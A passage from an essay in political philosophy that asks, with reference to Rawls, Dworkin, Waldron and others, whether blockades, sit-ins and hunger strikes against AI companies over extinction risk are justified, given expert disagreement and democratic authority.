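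John Rawls thinks citizens should usually engage in civil disobedience only against injustice that is serious and clear, after they have tried ordinary political appeals in good faith. His main examples are denials of equal basic liberties, such as the right to vote, and open violations of equal opportunity. If many groups have an equally good case for disobedience, they may have to coordinate so that they don't all disobey at once and damage respect for law.

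Rawls leaves most disputes about economic justice to ordinary politics because judging them requires theories, speculation and a mass of statistics, and it is hard to exclude self-interest and prejudice. Extinction estimates have the same weakness, since the protester needs several forecasts to conclude that AI will probably kill everyone. People could see without any forecast that Southern states were keeping Black citizens from voting. If the protester is right, the wrong is far more serious than anything on Rawls's list, but it isn't clear in his sense while well-informed people put the probability at 5% or less.

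She comes closer to meeting his standard if she objects instead that companies are exposing everyone to a 5% chance of death without asking them. A defender of the companies would reply that governments allow many risks nobody has individually accepted, such as those from power stations and air traffic. This reply is weak when the risk is 5%, because no government would knowingly license a power station with that chance of killing just the people living nearby.

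Rawls leaves each citizen to judge for herself whether her case meets his conditions, and he holds her responsible if she gets it wrong. He adds that she can't decide just as she pleases, so this doesn't automatically permit her to act on an estimate of 90%. She must reason from political principles that her fellow citizens share, which he expects to keep people's judgements from diverging too far. Citizens have no comparable shared basis for forecasting what AI will do. To judge responsibly, a citizen would therefore have to find out why better-informed people disagree with her, and she would again face all the requirements of the conciliatory view.

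### Dworkin on nuclear protest

Ronald Dworkin discussed a closer parallel in "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", a chapter of *A Matter of Principle* (1985). In the early 1980s, protesters in Western Europe broke the law to oppose the arrival of American nuclear missiles. Like protesters against AI, they feared that other people's decisions might kill almost everyone, and they faced experts who said the policy made everybody safer.

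Dworkin distinguishes three kinds of civil disobedience by what the lawbreaker believes. A Northerner who refused to hand over an escaped slave acted from *integrity*, because his conscience forbade what the law commanded. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters acted over *justice*, to oppose a majority that was oppressing a minority. He thinks the missile protesters acted mainly over *policy*, because they believed the majority had made a dangerous mistake that was bad for everyone, including itself.

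Most disobedience over AI extinction belongs in the same category as the missile protests. No law orders Kaufmyn to build AI, so obeying the law doesn't violate her conscience as it would have violated the Northerner's. Extinction would also kill OpenAI's staff and investors along with everyone else, which makes their decision to build AI look more like a terrible mistake than like oppression.

Some disobedience tries to persuade the majority, and some tries to make a policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up. The classification matters to whether the second strategy is justified. Dworkin thinks it can sometimes be right when the protest is about justice, since a majority has no right to oppress people. It is much harder to defend when the protest is about policy, because the protesters accept that the majority is entitled to decide what is in the common interest, yet try to force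 their own answer on it.

Persuasion is easier to justify because it leaves the decision with the majority. But Dworkin doubted that trespassing would help anyone understand a subject as complicated as nuclear deterrence. The British research on Just Stop Oil partly supports his doubt, since it found that most people had heard of the group but very few could describe its demand.

The protesters at OpenAI described their blockade as both obstruction and persuasion. Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system", while Reichstadter later defended the blockades by pointing to the worldwide attention they had attracted. The offices were closed, so the chain could hardly have slowed any research, and the protest makes much more sense as an attempt to persuade.

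No single description of the blockade serves Kaufmyn well both against Dworkin and in court. She should answer Dworkin by saying that it was a way of getting people to listen, which she could also have done from the pavement. That answer hurts her in court, because to show necessity she has to say that blocking the door was a way of averting the danger.

### Disagreement as a reason for common rules

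Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who live together need common decisions on many matters even though they disagree about what to decide. This disagreement is why they need political procedures. A majority vote respects people because it counts each opinion equally and doesn't require anyone to pretend to agree. Waldron applies this to disagreements about justice too, so he would not be satisfied by a protester's claim that the injustice is clear, which her opponents will often dispute.

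Thomas Christiano gives a related argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People make mistakes about the common good, and their mistakes tend to favour their own interests and reflect their own experience. Everyone therefore has a strong interest in an equal say over the rules they all live under. In effect, someone who overrides a democratic decision because she trusts her own judgement more treats her fellow citizens as inferiors.

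Unlike the arguments about peers, these don't depend on how good a judge the protester is. Even the best forecaster would have only one vote. As David Estlund asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The question applies equally to AI researchers. They may know better than anyone how likely extinction is, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everybody else must accept. If voters banned advanced AI against the advice of most researchers, the companies would have to comply.

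Waldron and Christiano also ask for something different from deference as philosophers of disagreement understand it. The protester may keep her 90% estimate and need not act as if the probability were 5%. She only has to pursue her aims within rules that give other people as much influence as she has. This requirement restricts her actions more than her beliefs, and it would still apply if she won the argument about her extinction estimate.

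It restricts some lawbreaking more than others. A person who openly breaks a minor law to get attention and then accepts arrest has gone beyond the rules to be heard, but she still leaves the final decision to everyone else. People who keep a laboratory closed until it gives up its research have made that decision themselves.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

The protesters' most obvious reply is that the AI companies haven't given anyone an equal say either, since there was no vote on whether OpenAI should try to build systems smarter than humans. The company can answer that its work is legal and that legislators could forbid it. But Waldron argues for respecting decisions that people have made together, and it is doubtful that a legislature decides a question by leaving it unsettled. Trespass law, however, is a decision made together, and a company's failure to consult the public doesn't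 give a few protesters authority to set that law aside for everyone.

Daniel Markovits offers the protesters a better argument in *Democratic Disobedience* (2005). He thinks disobedience can be justified when a democracy has never properly considered a question, perhaps because powerful interests keep it off the agenda. The disobedience may aim to make the public consider the question, but not to impose an answer. On this view, a protester could block a door to demand a vote or a public hearing, but not to enforce a ban she has been unable to win. Kaufmyn moved in this direction after her conviction, telling Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning to the legislators at City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

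Another reply is that many of the people at risk have no vote. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and they can't take part in the decision. This is a good reason for voters and legislators to give more weight to the future, but it doesn't give the protester more say than other citizens. A developer can also claim to speak for future people, who might be grateful for cures and wealth. Children and the citizens of other countries have a stronger complaint, because they are alive now, bear the same risk and have no say in what American legislators allow. Their complaint is partly about justice in Dworkin's sense, though he would still ask whether they see their own situation as the protester does.

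Procedures may also be too slow. If Kaufmyn's period of one to three years is right, extinction could come before governments negotiate a treaty. Rawls allows that some cases are so extreme that people need not try every legal means first. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas people who lose a vote can usually accept the result because they can campaign to reverse it later.

This is the best of the replies, because it doesn't require a high probability. Even a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster is a reason to want faster procedures than usual. But how far it excuses bypassing them depends on how soon the disaster is likely to come, and most surveyed experts would reject a date within three years. If sincerity and urgency were enough, anyone who sincerely believed in some other catastrophe could claim the same licence, including a religious sect that expected divine punishment for a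 city's sins.

### From a march to a long blockade

A protester who takes these arguments seriously can still do a lot. One way to choose an act is to ask whether someone who accepts the expert median, but agrees with her about everything else, would also consider it justified. The test doesn't require her to give up her own estimate. She can use it to learn whether she could defend the act to the people it burdens without first persuading them that she is right about extinction.

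The table applies the test at 5%, the 2023 survey's median for extinction or disempowerment.

| Act | Who bears most of the cost | Can it be undone? | Defensible at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The marchers, with some delay to traffic | Almost entirely | Yes |
| Hunger strike | The person fasting, and their family | Not if it causes lasting injury or death | Usually, if it stops in time |
| Brief sit-in | The protesters, office staff and police | Mostly, apart from a few lost hours | Yes, if sit-ins do more good than harm |
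| Prolonged blockade | Employees, visitors, police and courts | Not the lost time or any injuries | Probably not |

The hypothetical $20,000 march easily passes a cost-benefit test if the risk of extinction is 5%. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, it fails, because its expected benefit is only about $6,000. But people have a right to march for causes that others consider hopeless. Marching is one way citizens exercise their equal say, so it doesn't have to pass a cost-benefit test at anyone's estimate of the risk.

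A hunger strike on the pavement need not break any law, and most of the harm falls on the person who chooses it. People are entitled to risk their health for much less, as mountaineers do. But the harm can be permanent. Reichstadter ended his 2025 fast because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". A person who fasts to the death also puts pressure on the company's managers, who may feel they are being made responsible for killing her. In Dworkin's terms, that is closer to making a policy harder to pursue than to persuasion. Callender has set limits on how far he will let his health decline, which makes his fast easier to defend.

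The demand behind a fast matters as well. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% might support Callender's warning label but think it unreasonable to demand that a company end all its AI research, even though the method of protest is the same.

*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a recent sit-in, in which 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before the police removed them. If such a protest costs $30,000 in lost work, policing and court time, and helps as much as the invented blockade, its action threshold is just under 2%. A 5% estimate is above that threshold, so the protest passes as long as sit-ins do more good than harm. The protesters still impose a small burden on staff who never agreed to it, so they owe those people an explanation that doesn't depend on a 90% estimate.

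The $400,000 blockade has an action threshold of 25%. It isn't justified at the median estimate of any expert survey described earlier except the Summit on Existential Security's 25% for extinction or disempowerment, where it exactly breaks even. So a protester can defend a long blockade only to people who already roughly share her opinion, and most of the people she keeps out of the building won't. Of the acts considered here, a long blockade also does the most to take the decision away from everyone else.

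Kaufmyn's protest doesn't fit neatly into either of the last two rows. It used the methods of a blockade, but it took place on a Saturday and ended when the police cut the chain, so the disruption was probably closer to that of a sit-in. Someone who accepted the 5% median could therefore have thought it justified as a way of getting attention. The chain is harder to defend, because even a closed office may have guards or cleaners inside who need the door in a fire, and the protesters could have sat in front of it without locking it. Jenkins had some reason to describe the case as one about public safety, although the police had been willing to let the protest continue a few feet away.

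Even if a protester has less duty to defer to others when deciding how to act than when deciding what to believe, she may only rely more on her own estimate. Other people would still have a right not to be attacked.

One objection to the test is that the median may be wrong. If extinction is 90% likely, the test could stop a protester from staging a worthwhile blockade. That loss is real but limited while she remains free to march, fast, lobby and publish. It would be much greater if the test ruled out every effective form of protest, and she would then have a stronger argument for going beyond it.

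Companies can apply the test to their own decisions too. A developer who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% should ask whether he could justify his next system to someone who accepted the researchers' 5%. That would be harder than justifying the students' two hours in an office, because his mistake could kill the people who disagreed with him.
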